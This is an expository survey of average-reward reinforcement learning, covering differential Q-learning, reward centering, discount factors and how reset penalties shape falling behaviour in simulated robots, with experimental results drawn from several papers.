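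In the example of Routes A and B, suppose all the estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The first trip along Route A gives δ = 1, so Q for Route A rises to 0.1 and R̄ rises to 0.05. The second trip starts and ends at the junction, where Route A now has the highest estimate, so the two Q terms cancel and δ is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. If the agent took only Route A, R̄ would approach 1. If it keeps trying both routes, R̄ approaches 1.5, the rate on Route B, and the agent comes to prefer that route.

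If the agent instead estimated the average from the rewards it received, the estimate would reflect how the agent explores as well as the policy it is learning. In the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, Naik (2024) describes using δ to update the average as the central idea that made the convergence proofs possible.

The theorem requires that the agent can reach any state from any other, and that the correct table is unique apart from a constant added to every entry. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must update every entry infinitely often, and none disproportionately rarely. Under these conditions, R̄ converges to the best achievable average, and so does the average reward of the policy derived from the table.

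Wan and colleagues tested the algorithm on the queue with ten servers, in 30 runs of 80,000 steps. The average reward typically rose from about 2.2, which the program can earn by accepting every customer, to about 2.6. The optimum is close to 2.7, and the program was still taking random actions 10% of the time. An older method, RVI Q-learning, did as well at its best. It estimates the average from the table itself, and its simplest version uses a single entry that the designer picks. When Wan and colleagues tried all 88 entries, the method worked well with entries for common situations but badly with entries for rare ones, such as all ten servers being free. To pick a good entry, a designer would need to know roughly how a good policy behaves.

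The proof that differential Q-learning converges covers only agents with a full table, and for those agents discounting also has a policy that is best in every state. For an agent with a limited network, average reward defines what the agent should look for, but the proof doesn't guarantee that differential Q-learning will find it.

### Average reward with neural networks

The evidence for neural networks comes from experiments. Soft actor-critic is a widely used discounted algorithm in which one network chooses actions and another estimates their value. It adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random. In *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) removed γ and subtracted a learned estimate of the average reward, including the bonus. Without γ, adding a constant to every value estimate leaves the estimates equally valid, so the researchers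 fixed the constant by setting the value at one arbitrary reference point to zero.

They trained the new algorithm on six simulated walking and swimming tasks, with 20 random seeds each, against three earlier average-reward algorithms. It learned fastest and reached the highest scores overall, while the earlier algorithms made no meaningful progress on some tasks, including the most complex one, a simulated humanoid. Since all four algorithms optimize average reward, this comparison is better evidence about the randomness bonus and other design choices than about discounting.

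The new algorithm also outperformed the original soft actor-critic, which uses discounting, in the tasks where Adamczyk and colleagues compared them. In Swimmer, the original scored poorly over 30 seeds at the usual γ of 0.99. It could solve the task after careful tuning, but small changes in γ made a large difference.

However, the average-reward version also has a setting to choose, the penalty for falling over. Some of the robots can fall, which normally ends the run. To make the task continuing, Adamczyk and colleagues treated a fall as a reset with a penalty of about ten times the recent average reward. Earlier work used a fixed penalty of 100, which may be far too large or too small when rewards have a different scale. Adamczyk and colleagues say that even defining the best penalty is an open question.

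### Goals that only an endless run can meet

Some goals are easier to state as a condition on the agent's whole future than as a reward, such as "visit the charging point again and again, forever" or "eventually reach the safe area and stay there". Both are omega-regular, meaning that a machine with finitely many memory states can check an endless run by watching whether certain transitions, called accepting transitions, keep occurring. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate such goals into average reward. They consider only goals that no finite beginning can spoil, which excludes "never enter the kitchen" because one visit breaks it permanently. Average reward is likewise unaffected by any finite beginning.

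The checking machine runs alongside the task, and the agent sees the machine's state as well as its own. The agent receives 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for other steps. It can also return the machine to its initial state at any time, for a penalty. This reset clears only the record of progress and doesn't move the agent. Without resets, the machine can reach a state from which it recognizes only one way of meeting the goal. The agent then can't get from every combined state to every other, which differential Q-learning requires it to be able to do.

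Kazemi and colleagues prove that with a large enough penalty for resetting, a policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of meeting the goal. The proof rules out policies that keep resetting, because the penalties make their average negative, while any policy that eventually stops resetting averages at least 0. The result applies to policies that always act the same way in the same combined state. An agent with unlimited memory could reset after one step, then after two, then after three, continuing forever. Its resets would become so rare that its average would match that of a successful policy, but it would still fail the goal.

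In the main experiment, Kazemi and colleagues compared differential Q-learning, an average-reward method, with two older translations that use discounted Q-learning. For each method and task, they drew 200 random combinations of settings and trained on each for 10 million steps without returning the agent to its starting state. In every task, at least some settings of differential Q-learning met the goal with probability 1, while in many tasks no settings of the discounted methods did.

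This doesn't show that discounting made the older methods fail, because they also had no option to reset the checking machine. When Kazemi and colleagues periodically returned the agent to its starting state, for the discounted methods only, those methods also learned successful policies. Neither approach was then consistently faster to train. The average-reward method took 1 second on a small frozen-lake task, compared with 20 and 10 seconds for the others, but 16 seconds on a grid with 1,296 states, where the others took about 3 seconds.

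The same paper also covers maximizing average reward among the policies that meet a goal. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step in one place but must keep returning to another that gives no reward. If it stays k steps in the rewarding place before each two-step detour, its average is k/(k+2), or 0.98 for k = 98. A longer stay always improves the average, so no fixed k is best, but a policy whose stays keep getting longer meets the goal and has an average of 1. Kazemi and colleagues' method learned a policy with a fixed rule that met the goal with probability 1 and averaged 0.999.

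## Adding a constant to every reward: why standard learners fail and how subtracting the average helps

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing task, but it can stop an agent from learning. Naik discovered this through a bug that added 1 to every reward in never-ending versions of some miniature Atari games. With the extra 1, DQN, a version of Q-learning that stores its estimates in a neural network, learned nothing. A network version of differential Q-learning performed almost the same with or without it. After reproducing the failure in smaller problems, Naik and three co-authors developed reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the average reward from each reward before the agent learns from it.

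### How a large constant hides small differences

The comparison of Routes A and B used an approximation for discounted values when γ is close to 1. The exact version, which goes back to Blackwell's 1962 paper, comes from a Laurent series, an expansion in powers of 1−γ:

v(s) = r(π)/(1−γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s).

As before, v(s) is a policy's discounted value in state s and r(π) is its average reward. The state's differential value is ṽ(s), and e(s) is the vanishing error that the approximation left out. The first term is the same in every state, so it can't help the agent choose between actions. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while the other two terms stay small.

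Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a circle. The agent moves from A to B to C and back to A, earning 3 on the step from A to B and nothing on the other two. Its average reward is 1 per step.

| γ | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | r(π)/(1−γ) | A, B and C without the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 | 5 | 1.15, −1.07, −0.08 |
| 0.9 | 11.07 | 8.97 | 9.96 | 10 | 1.07, −1.03, −0.04 |
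| 0.99 | 101.01 | 99.00 | 100.00 | 100 | 1.01, −1.00, 0.00 |

The differential values are 1, −1 and 0, and the last column approaches them as γ rises. At γ = 0.99, a 1% error in one estimate is as large as the difference between A and C. If the designer adds 8 to every reward, the discounted values rise to about 900, and a 1% error is nine times that difference.

The constant also takes a long time to learn. Suppose all three estimates start at 0 and the agent repeatedly updates them together, moving each a tenth of the way towards its target. The target for a state is the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state, which is too low at first, so each update closes only a fraction 0.1(1−γ) of the gap between the average estimate and its final level. At γ = 0.99 the estimates need 693 updates to get halfway to 100, and at γ = 0.999 they need about 6,900 to get halfway to 1,000. By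 contrast, the errors in the differences between states halve in fewer than five updates.

The slow climb matters because an agent that chooses its own actions updates some estimates far more often than others. If it updated them all equally often, it could ignore the climb and act on the differences. When the offset is positive and the estimates start at 0, the estimate for an action the agent has tried many times can rise above the estimate for a better action it has rarely tried. A negative offset pushes the estimates for familiar actions below those for untried ones, so the agent explores more, whether or not that is useful. A neural network must also use the same weights to fit both the large number that all the estimates share and the small differences between them.

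Networks usually have a bias weight, a number that they add to their output in every state, which could in principle hold the constant. Naik found that the learned bias weight was rarely close to the right value. The learner adjusts all the weights together, so the constant need not end up in the bias weight.

### Two ways to estimate the average

The simplest estimate is a running average of the rewards. If R is the latest reward, R̄ the estimate and β a small step size, the agent updates

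R̄ ← R̄ + β(R − R̄).

This estimates the average reward of the policy the agent is following, so any reward lost to exploration lowers the estimate. This makes it biased for an algorithm such as Q-learning, which instead learns about the policy that always takes the best action.

Naik and colleagues show how large the bias can be in a row of seven states. Stepping off the right end gives a reward of 7, stepping off the left end gives 1, and either way the agent returns to the middle. A policy that goes left or right with equal probability has an average reward of 0.25. If the agent evaluates that policy while going right 70% of the time, it earns about 0.73 per step, and a plain running average would approach that number. The agent can correct for its choice of actions by giving more weight to rewards from actions that the equal-probability policy takes more often than it does. Even then,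 the estimate settled at around 0.5, because the agent still spent more time near the right end than that policy would.

An estimate of the average reward that is too high by k lowers every centered value by k/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and a true average of 0.25, an estimate of 0.5 leaves a constant of −25 in the values. This is as far from zero as the +25 that centering was supposed to remove, so the agent loses the benefit of centering, although the differences between states are still correct.

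The second estimator, which Naik and colleagues call value-based centering, updates R̄ with δ, the prediction error from differential Q-learning. The only change is a γ in its formula:

δ = R − R̄ + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A).

The agent still adds αδ to the table entry Q(S, A) and ηαδ to R̄. Setting γ = 1 gives differential Q-learning, and setting η = 0 with R̄ fixed at 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. In the row of seven states, the corresponding method for evaluating a policy gave an estimate of just over 0.2, much closer to 0.25 than the corrected running average was.

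Value-based centering doesn't find the average exactly when γ is below 1. For any R̄, some set of values makes the prediction errors cancel out, so the errors alone can't identify the right one. But the table and R̄ both start at 0 and change in proportion, so R̄ always equals η times the sum of the table's entries, and only one solution satisfies that condition. If the policy visits all N combinations of state and action equally often, the estimate settles at

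R̄ = r(π) × ηN/(1 − γ + ηN).

In the three-state circle, N is 3 because the agent has only one action in each state. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, R̄ settles at 0.968, which reduces the constant in the values from 100 to 3.2. The average value estimate gets halfway to its final level in 22 updates instead of 693. A larger task has a larger N, which brings R̄ closer to the true average. However, Naik and colleagues offer the formula only as a rule of thumb when some state-action combinations are more common than others.

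Centering adds noise to the updates because R̄ keeps changing while the agent learns. In the row of seven states, when the agent followed the policy it was evaluating, centering with the running average reduced the error in the values much sooner than not centering, but the final error was slightly higher. Naik suggests using a large step size for R̄ while its errors are large and a smaller one later.

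Keeping the average separate also lets a designer change γ during training. An agent that has learned the three-state circle at γ = 0.9 has an average of 1 and centered values of 1.07, −1.03 and −0.04. To move to γ = 0.99, it can add 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 to each centered value. This gives 101.07, 98.97 and 99.96, all within 0.1 of the correct values. An ordinary learner would have to raise each estimate from about 10 to about 100 through experience.

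### A queue, a pendulum and falling fruit

Naik and colleagues first compared Q-learning with and without value-based centering on the queue with ten servers. Without centering, performance improved as γ rose and then got worse. Performance with centering didn't decline as γ rose, even at γ = 1, and was at least as good at every γ. To check whether the constant was responsible, they recorded the learned value of the best action in states that came up late in training. The queue's best possible average reward is close to 2.7, so the constant should be about 2.7/(1−γ).

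| γ | 2.7/(1−γ) | Learned value, no centering | Learned value, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 13.5 | 13 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 26.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 270 | 268 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 2,700 | 1,434 | 0.5 |

The uncentered learner's values were close to the expected constant at every γ up to 0.99. At γ = 0.999 they were only a little over halfway to it, which suggests they were still rising when training ended.

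The experimenters then added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to every reward. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, while the centered learner behaved much the same in all five. The experimenters subtracted the offset from the rewards before plotting them, to make the comparison fair.

In the Pendulum task, the agent swings a pendulum up and tries to keep it upright, with a penalty proportional to its angle from vertical. DQN learned good policies at γ = 0.8 and 0.9, but Naik reports that it learned nothing useful in 100,000 steps at γ = 0.99 or above. With centering, it also learned well at those higher discount factors, including γ = 1. A discount factor of 0.5 was too low with or without centering, because centering can speed up learning at a given γ but doesn't increase the weight the objective gives to later rewards.

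In Catch, the agent moves a crate to catch falling fruit. A catch gives a reward of 1, a miss gives −1 and all other steps give 0. Because these rewards are already spread around zero, Q-learning with simple hand-designed features did well without centering at every discount factor tested. When the experimenters subtracted 2 from every reward, the uncentered version learned much more slowly at discount factors above 0.9, but the centered version was almost unaffected.

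Tuning the step size can avoid some of the harm from an offset. When DQN learned Catch from the full grid of pixels, the offset changed how fast it learned at most step sizes. But with the best step size for each offset, DQN learned at about the same speed in every case. A designer who doesn't know the offset in advance, or whose rewards drift over time, can't choose the step size that way.

### Fifteen simulated-robot tasks

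The tasks so far are all small. Wan and colleagues tested the same two changes, a higher γ and an offset, on 15 simulated-robot tasks with four widely used algorithms. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), its successor TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC) reuse old experience. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns only from recent experience with its current policy. The tasks come in three groups of five: without resets, with automatic resets after a fall or similar failure, and with resets that the agent can request. Resets count as ordinary steps.

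Each algorithm trained for 3 million steps in each of ten runs. The results below show how much raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, or adding 100 to every reward, changed the final average reward. Wan and colleagues subtracted the added 100 before comparing rewards. The baseline is a policy that acts at random, so a change of −100% means the agent ended up no better than random. Humanoid and Walker2d are walking tasks with automatic resets, and the other two tasks have no resets.

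| Task | Change | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | higher γ | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| Humanoid | +100 | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| Walker2d | higher γ | −14% | −4% | −16% | −37% |
| Walker2d | +100 | −50% | −69% | −44% | −44% |
| Pusher | higher γ | −7% | −6% | −16% | −8% |
| Pusher | +100 | −239% | −232% | −17% | −28% |
| Swimmer | higher γ | −89% | +709% | +685% | +68% |
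| Swimmer | +100 | −96% | −97% | −12% | −99% |

The offset did more damage than the higher discount factor. It lowered the average reward in 59 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, and in 13 of them the agent did worse than random. Subtracting 100 had a similar effect overall. Raising the discount factor lowered the average reward in 53 combinations, though some of the smaller drops could be due to chance.

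The size of the offset helps explain this. The trained walkers in Hopper earn about 4 per step, so at γ = 0.99 the constant in their values is about 400. Adding 100 to every reward raises it to about 10,400, while raising γ to 0.999 raises it to only about 4,000.

An offset leaves the best policy unchanged, so any loss must come from the learning. Raising γ enlarges the constant but also changes the objective, and that change can be for the better. The clearest case is Swimmer, where TD3 and SAC improved about eightfold over a random policy's score when γ rose, and PPO improved by 68%, although DDPG collapsed. The gains are so large partly because the agents had learned little at γ = 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues also found that SAC did poorly in Swimmer at γ = 0.99, so that discount factor may be too low for the task. If so, looking further ahead helped three of the algorithms more than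 the larger constant hurt them.

### How much centering gained

Wan and colleagues then added value-based centering to all four algorithms, without any artificial offset, and measured the average reward over a million steps of training. The mean improvements were 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO, though a few tasks account for much of the improvement.

| Algorithm | Mean gain over 15 tasks | Mean gain without Swimmer | Median gain |
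|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 28% | 10% |
| TD3 | 22% | 17% | 11% |
| SAC | 158% | 7% | 3% |
| PPO | 9% | 7% | 4% |

SAC's mean gain depends almost entirely on Swimmer, where the gain was 2,273%. The typical gain for each algorithm is between 3% and 11%. Gains were larger on Humanoid with automatic resets, at 103%, 110%, 58% and 13% in the order of the table. Centering seldom hurt performance, and the largest loss was 7%, for SAC in a task where a humanoid robot has to stand up. The comparison slightly favors centering because it uses each learner's best settings, and the centered learners were tested with more settings, including a step size for R̄ and a third discount factor.

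Subtracting the average reward produced mean gains of 11% for DQN, 22% for SAC and 19% for PPO across six Atari games. The results varied between games, with PPO gaining 78% in BeamRider and losing 14% in Seaquest. Rewards in these tasks are −1, 0 or 1, and the trained agents averaged no more than about 0.14 per step, so the constant in the values was at most about 14 at γ = 0.99. The gains therefore suggest that even a fairly small constant can slow a network's learning.

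When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward or subtracted 100 from it, centering prevented nearly all the damage. In the ten tasks with resets, the centered agents' final average reward never changed by more than 8%. Without centering, it fell in every case, by 9% to 283%. In Swimmer, the centered results still varied a lot, from a 19% loss to a 134% gain, but the algorithms often failed to learn that task even without an offset.

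The results for γ are less favorable, and here Wan and colleagues disagree with Naik and colleagues. In the smaller tasks, centered learners did as well near γ = 1 as at lower discount factors. In the larger ones, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 often still hurt performance, though usually less than without centering. In Humanoid with automatic resets, centering reduced the drops from 42–75% to 3–13%. For a four-legged robot that had to learn without resets, centering reduced DDPG's drop from 47% to 10% but made little difference to the other three algorithms. TD3's average reward fell 66% with centering and 60% without it, and SAC's fell 41% either way. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning γ even with centering.

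They explain that the algorithms could not solve the hardest tasks even at γ = 0.99, and that a longer horizon makes those tasks harder. This fits the formula for discounted values, since centering removes only the first term. The agent still has to work out how an action affects rewards hundreds of steps later, and a higher γ gives those distant effects more weight. In a small task such as Catch, where the fruit lands within a few steps, this may hardly matter.

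Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, found that SAC with a running estimate of the average reward was less sensitive to γ than the usual episodic version, especially near γ = 1. Their version also treated failures as ordinary steps instead of ends of episodes, so centering may explain only part of the difference.

### Why the biased estimator still worked

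Wan and colleagues were surprised to find that subtracting the running average helped DDPG, TD3 and SAC. It should be a poor choice for these algorithms because they learn about one policy while following a noisier one. The mean gains were 17% for DDPG, 15% for TD3 and 92% for SAC, although SAC's gain was only 3% without Swimmer. The running average probably helped because, as Naik and colleagues had explained earlier, its bias is small when the two policies are similar. These agents explore by adding modest noise to the actions they have learned, so they receive roughly as much reward as the learned policy would. The agent that went right 70% of the time while evaluating a policy that went left and right equally often was a much harder case because its two policies differed more.

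Wan and colleagues also tried subtracting the average estimated value of a fixed sample of states and actions, a method similar to the one in RVI Q-learning. This helped in some tasks and hurt in others, and PPO did 2% worse on average. Value-based centering was the most reliable of the three methods.

It can go wrong in deep networks, however. With a table, the update adds αδ to the entry, so the agent can work out from the prediction error exactly how far an estimate will move. With a network, the update also changes estimates for other states, and the estimate being updated may move by more or less than αδ. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, work this out for a simple learner whose estimate is a weighted sum of features. Its estimate moves by αδ times the sum of the squared features. With four features all equal to 1,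 for example, it moves by 4αδ.

The convergence proofs require R̄ to follow the actual changes in the estimates. If R̄ follows the raw prediction errors instead, the mismatches can add up over successive updates, and they also affect learning because the agent uses R̄ to calculate the next prediction error. Rojas and Lee therefore update the network first, measure how much its estimates changed for that batch of experience, divide by the step size and use the result to update R̄.

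In the Atari game Breakout, the average-reward estimate in a network version of differential Q-learning could diverge when the algorithm used raw prediction errors. Using the measured changes made the estimate more stable. With reward centering in Pong, both versions were stable, but the one with measured changes scored higher over eight runs. The Pong result is consistent with the success of raw errors in Wan and colleagues' experiments. Rojas and Lee don't claim to have found the only cause of instability, and they have no bound on the mismatch in deep networks.

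### Steps that last different amounts of time

Centering also needs care when some decisions take longer than others. In *ReBound*, Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast around an indoor track, with the learner choosing 20 actions per second. After a collision, a separate controller takes over, moves the car clear and hands back control, usually within a few seconds. The learner treats the collision and recovery as one long step, with no reward during the recovery.

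If that long step lasts L ordinary steps, the learner has to subtract the average L times, with the usual discounting. The total is

R̄ + γR̄ + … + γᴸ⁻¹R̄ = R̄(1−γᴸ)/(1−γ).

This lowers every value by R̄/(1−γ), however long the recovery takes. If γ = 0.99, the average reward is 0.5 and the recovery takes three seconds (L = 61), the learner should subtract about 23. If it subtracted only 0.5, as it does for an ordinary step, it would overvalue a collision by about 22. The bonus of 10 per decision on Routes A and B caused the same problem by favoring the route with more decisions.

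Learners commonly treat a collision as the end of the episode instead, even if the car drives on afterwards. Honda and colleagues point out that this adds a hidden penalty, because the agent ignores all the reward it would earn after recovering. In the example, a typical state is worth about 50 and the recovery delays that value by 61 steps, so the hidden penalty is about 27. If the recovery were immediate, the penalty would be close to 50, so this method exaggerates the harm of a collision more when the car recovers faster.

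### Why centering is safe only where nothing ends

Suppose a designer treats the collision as an ending and also centers the rewards. Without centering, the car loses about 50 by crashing, because a typical state is worth 50 and the ending is worth 0. With centering, a typical state is also worth about 0, so the car has little reason to avoid the crash beyond any explicit penalty.

Naik and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an agent in a grid receives −1 per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest path. The average reward is −1, so centering turns every reward into 0. All policies then have the same total, and reaching the goal no longer improves the agent's return. In CartPole, where each step with the pole up gives a reward of 1, centering would likewise make dropping the pole immediately as good as balancing it.

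A small error in the estimate R̄ can reverse what the agent learns to do, which is worse than making the policies equal. If R̄ falls to −1.1 in the grid, each step gives a centered reward of 0.1, and the agent does best by never reaching the goal. If R̄ is −0.9, each step gives −0.1, and the shortest path is still best. In a continuing task, the same error would shift every value equally and would not change the best policy.

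Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change which policy is best if all runs have the same length, because every policy loses the same total. Naik and colleagues also cite experiments in which subtracting a well-chosen constant helped in some episodic tasks. But there the designer chooses the constant to suit the task, whereas in centering it is computed from the rewards the agent receives.

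When γ is below 1, a designer could make centering consistent with an ending by changing the ending's value from 0 to −R̄/(1−γ). This has the same effect as subtracting R̄ at every step forever after the end. In the grid at γ = 0.99, reaching the goal would then be worth 100 and every step before it would give 0, so the shortest path would be best again. The large constant would remain, but only at the goal, and the agent would have to learn how far each state is from the goal.

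## A hopping robot that learns to fall: removing the end of the episode

The one-legged robot in Hopper has three motorized joints, and its designers wanted it to hop forward. The documentation page *Hopper*, from the Farama Foundation, which maintains the benchmark, gives the reward for each step of 0.008 seconds as

1 if the robot has not fallen + forward speed − a small cost for effort.

The robot counts as fallen if its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, about 11 degrees. In the standard task a fall ends the run, and a run without a fall stops after 1,000 steps.

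Farrahi and Mahmood made each fall trigger a reset that put the robot back upright. They kept the reward function and trained their continuing version of SAC for a million steps. The agent learned to dive forward, fall, and dive again after each reset.

### What the 1 per step is for

The 1 is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for each step on which the robot has not fallen. It matters most early in training, when the robot can't yet hop and earns almost nothing for speed, so the bonus is nearly all it loses by falling.

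*Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a two-legged walker whose runs ended when it fell, and scored the results without the bonus. The agent trained with a bonus of 1 did far better than the other two. With no bonus the robot tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced and never took a step. *A K-fold Method for Baseline Estimation in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2017) had already described diving forward as a behavior that learners could get stuck in on Hopper, even though a dive there ended the run and the reward included the bonus.

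In Humanoid the survival bonus is 5 per step, so standing still for 1,000 steps earns nearly 5,000. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018) points out that earlier researchers had counted 5,280 as success. The paper's search method kept finding policies that stood still, so its designers subtracted the bonus during training to get the robots moving. Designers still use survival bonuses. *HuMBLE* (2026) gives legged robots one to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

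### Two scores for the same dive

Farrahi and Mahmood measured each policy by its average reward per step and its total reward between resets. The continuing learner had a higher average reward than the ordinary episodic learner in most runs, but its total reward between resets was less than 1,000. A robot that stands still for a whole run scores about 1,000 in total.

Wan and colleagues trained Hopper in a similar way, with a penalty of 10 per reset, and their results show how both scores can be right. Their continuing SAC agents fell about 52 times in 10,000 steps, or about once every 190 steps, and earned 4.2 per step, which gives a total reward of about 800 between falls.

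Ending the episode when the robot falls adds a hidden penalty, as it did for the car's collisions. At γ = 0.99, an agent that hops well loses a return of about 400 by falling, of which 100 comes from the bonus. If a fall only resets the robot, the agent loses the bonus for one step and is upright again. Diving then earns more per step than hopping, because it reaches a higher forward speed and the lost bonus is small.

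This strategy depends on the free return to standing. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) trained agents on a version of Hopper in which a fall did not end the run, and SAC earned about as much as in the standard version. A Hopper that can't get up after a fall can't hop any further, which probably gave the agent enough reason to stay upright. But in *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning* (2019), a Hopper whose falls did not signal the end of an episode started rolling along the ground, and the researchers rewrote its reward to make it hop.

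### The price of a fall

Suppose a robot falls once every T steps. It earns v per step for speed, after subtracting effort, and the designer charges C for each fall. The robot collects the bonus on every step except the one on which it falls, so its average reward over one cycle is

(vT + (T − 1) − C)/T = v + 1 − (1 + C)/T.

In a continuing task, the survival bonus becomes an offset of 1, which does not change how policies rank, and a penalty of 1 per fall. Spread over 150 steps, that penalty is less than 0.01 per step. Until version 5 of the benchmark, a bug gave the robot the bonus even on the step when it fell, which removed the penalty. The Farama Foundation reports in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* that fixing the bug made learning faster.

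Without the bonus, the average is v − C/T. The table uses made-up speeds of 3 per step for a robot that hops without falling and 3.4 for one that moves more recklessly.

| Charge per fall | Hopping, no falls | Reckless, a fall every 150 steps | Reckless, a fall every 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.40 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.73 | 3.33 |
| 500 | 3.00 | 0.07 | 3.07 |
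| 1,000 | 3.00 | −3.27 | 2.73 |

Falling stops being worthwhile when the charge exceeds the gain in speed multiplied by the length of the cycle. This threshold is 0.4 × 150 = 60 for the frequent diver and 600 for the robot that rarely falls, so a charge that stops frequent diving can leave an occasional fall worthwhile. The fraction describes what a policy earns, but a discounting learner weighs falls somewhat differently. At γ = 0.99, it gives a charge 150 steps away only 22% of its full weight.

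Farrahi and Mahmood removed the bonus and added a penalty of 500 per fall. The continuing learner then did as well as the episodic one, as measured by the original reward. They made both changes at once, but the bonus was worth only 1 per fall, so the penalty must account for nearly all of the new incentive to stay up. They had similar success with smaller penalties on three other robots, using 100 for Walker2d and 50 each for Ant and Humanoid.

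They took the penalty from Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, who reset their robots after a fall and imposed a penalty of 100. Zhang and Ross trained Humanoid with an average-reward algorithm and with its discounted counterpart, using the same resets and penalty for both. The average-reward policy stayed up for all 10,000 steps of the test with all ten random seeds. The discounted policy, at its best discount factor of 0.95, typically fell after about 450 steps. A robot trained for average reward can therefore learn to avoid falling if the penalty is large enough.

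The right penalty for a fall depends on the task and the algorithm. Zhang and Ross found that their results hardly changed with the size of the penalty. Hisaki and Ono (2024), in *RVI-SAC*, compared fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on the four-legged Ant, using an average-reward version of SAC, and every value except 10 made performance worse. Their own method lets the designer limit how often the robot may fall. It estimates the frequency of falls, which is 1/T in the fraction above, and adjusts the penalty to keep that frequency within the limit. A designer may find it easier to set a limit, such as one fall in 1,000 steps, than to choose a penalty.

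### Humanoids that fall 164 times

In a broader comparison, Wan and colleagues trained four algorithms on five robots, once treating a fall as a reset with a penalty of 10 and once treating it as the end of the episode. They then ran all the policies for 10,000 steps in the continuing task.

| Robot and algorithm | Average reward, continuing | Average reward, episodic | Resets, continuing | Resets, episodic |
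|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 8.01 | 6.16 | 164 | 1.4 |
| Hopper, SAC | 4.20 | 3.96 | 52 | 11 |
| Walker2d, SAC | 5.79 | 5.01 | 91 | 24 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4.59 | 5.40 | 22 | 2.3 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC | 13.07 | 8.57 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

In Humanoid, the continuing SAC agents fell about once every 61 steps. The penalty of 10 per fall lowered their reward by 0.16 per step, much less than the 1.85 per step by which they outscored the episodic agents. The survival bonus gave them little reason to be careful, since even a random policy, which falls constantly, averages about 4.6 per step.

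The continuing objective gave a higher average reward in 16 of the 20 combinations of robot and algorithm, and more resets in 13. For the three robots that reset when they fall over, it gave more resets in 11 of 12 combinations. The last two rows of the table show exceptions to the pattern of higher reward with more resets. With TD3, the continuing Walker2d agents fell more often but received less reward. The continuing HalfCheetah agents, which reset when they flip over, received more reward with fewer resets. In both cases, how well the algorithm learned seems to have mattered more than the incentive to fall.

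The same pattern appeared in six Atari games, where losing a life carried a penalty of 1 and the game restarted when all lives were gone. Across three algorithms, the continuing agents received more reward per step in 17 of 18 comparisons and restarted more often in 15, though some of the differences were small. In Seaquest, DQN nearly doubled its average reward, from 0.046 to 0.085 per step, and used up all its lives 25 times in 10,000 steps instead of 11.

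Wan and colleagues then changed the penalty for a reset from 10 to either 1 or 100. The average rewards below leave out this penalty.

| Robot and algorithm | Average reward, cost 1 | Average reward, cost 100 | Resets, cost 1 | Resets, cost 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 7.64 | 7.61 | 215 | 2.2 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 6.21 | 7.78 | 275 | 5.5 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 7.66 | 6.28 | 202 | 112 |
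| Walker2d, SAC | 5.84 | 5.75 | 76 | 198 |
| Ant, DDPG | 7.13 | 4.60 | 21 | 29 |

For SAC on Humanoid, the higher reset cost removed 99% of the 215 falls and left the average reward almost unchanged. The agent could run more steadily at nearly the same speed, but it had no incentive to learn to do so when the reset cost was 1. TD3 even received more reward with the higher cost, which is why Wan and colleagues suggest tuning the reset cost as a setting of the algorithm as well as treating it as part of the task.

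Raising the reset penalty reduced the number of resets in 15 of the 20 combinations. Resets increased in Walker2d with SAC, but the results varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance. In Ant with DDPG, the agent flipped over slightly more often and received much less reward, so the higher penalty seems to have made learning harder.

Falls were harder to reduce in Hopper than in Humanoid. With a penalty of 100 per fall, SAC agents still fell 35 times in 10,000 steps. Subtracting the penalties lowers their average reward from 4.26 to about 3.9. The episodic SAC agents, which fell 11 times, would also have averaged about 3.9 with the same penalty. The two styles of hopping are therefore about equally good at this penalty, which helps explain why Farrahi and Mahmood used 500 for Hopper when 50 was enough for Humanoid.

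### When the agent can ask for a reset

In Wan and colleagues' tasks with resets on request, the policy also output the probability of a reset on each step. A robot that fell stayed down unless it got up or was reset, and each reset carried a penalty of 10.

In principle an agent could do better this way, because it could skip resets it didn't need. PPO did do better with HalfCheetah and Ant. But all four algorithms did considerably worse with Humanoid, where the agent had to learn to recognize the many positions from which it couldn't recover. DDPG ended up requesting about 3,120 resets in 10,000 steps, nearly one every three steps. Its average reward was 4.1, less than a random policy earns when the resets are automatic.

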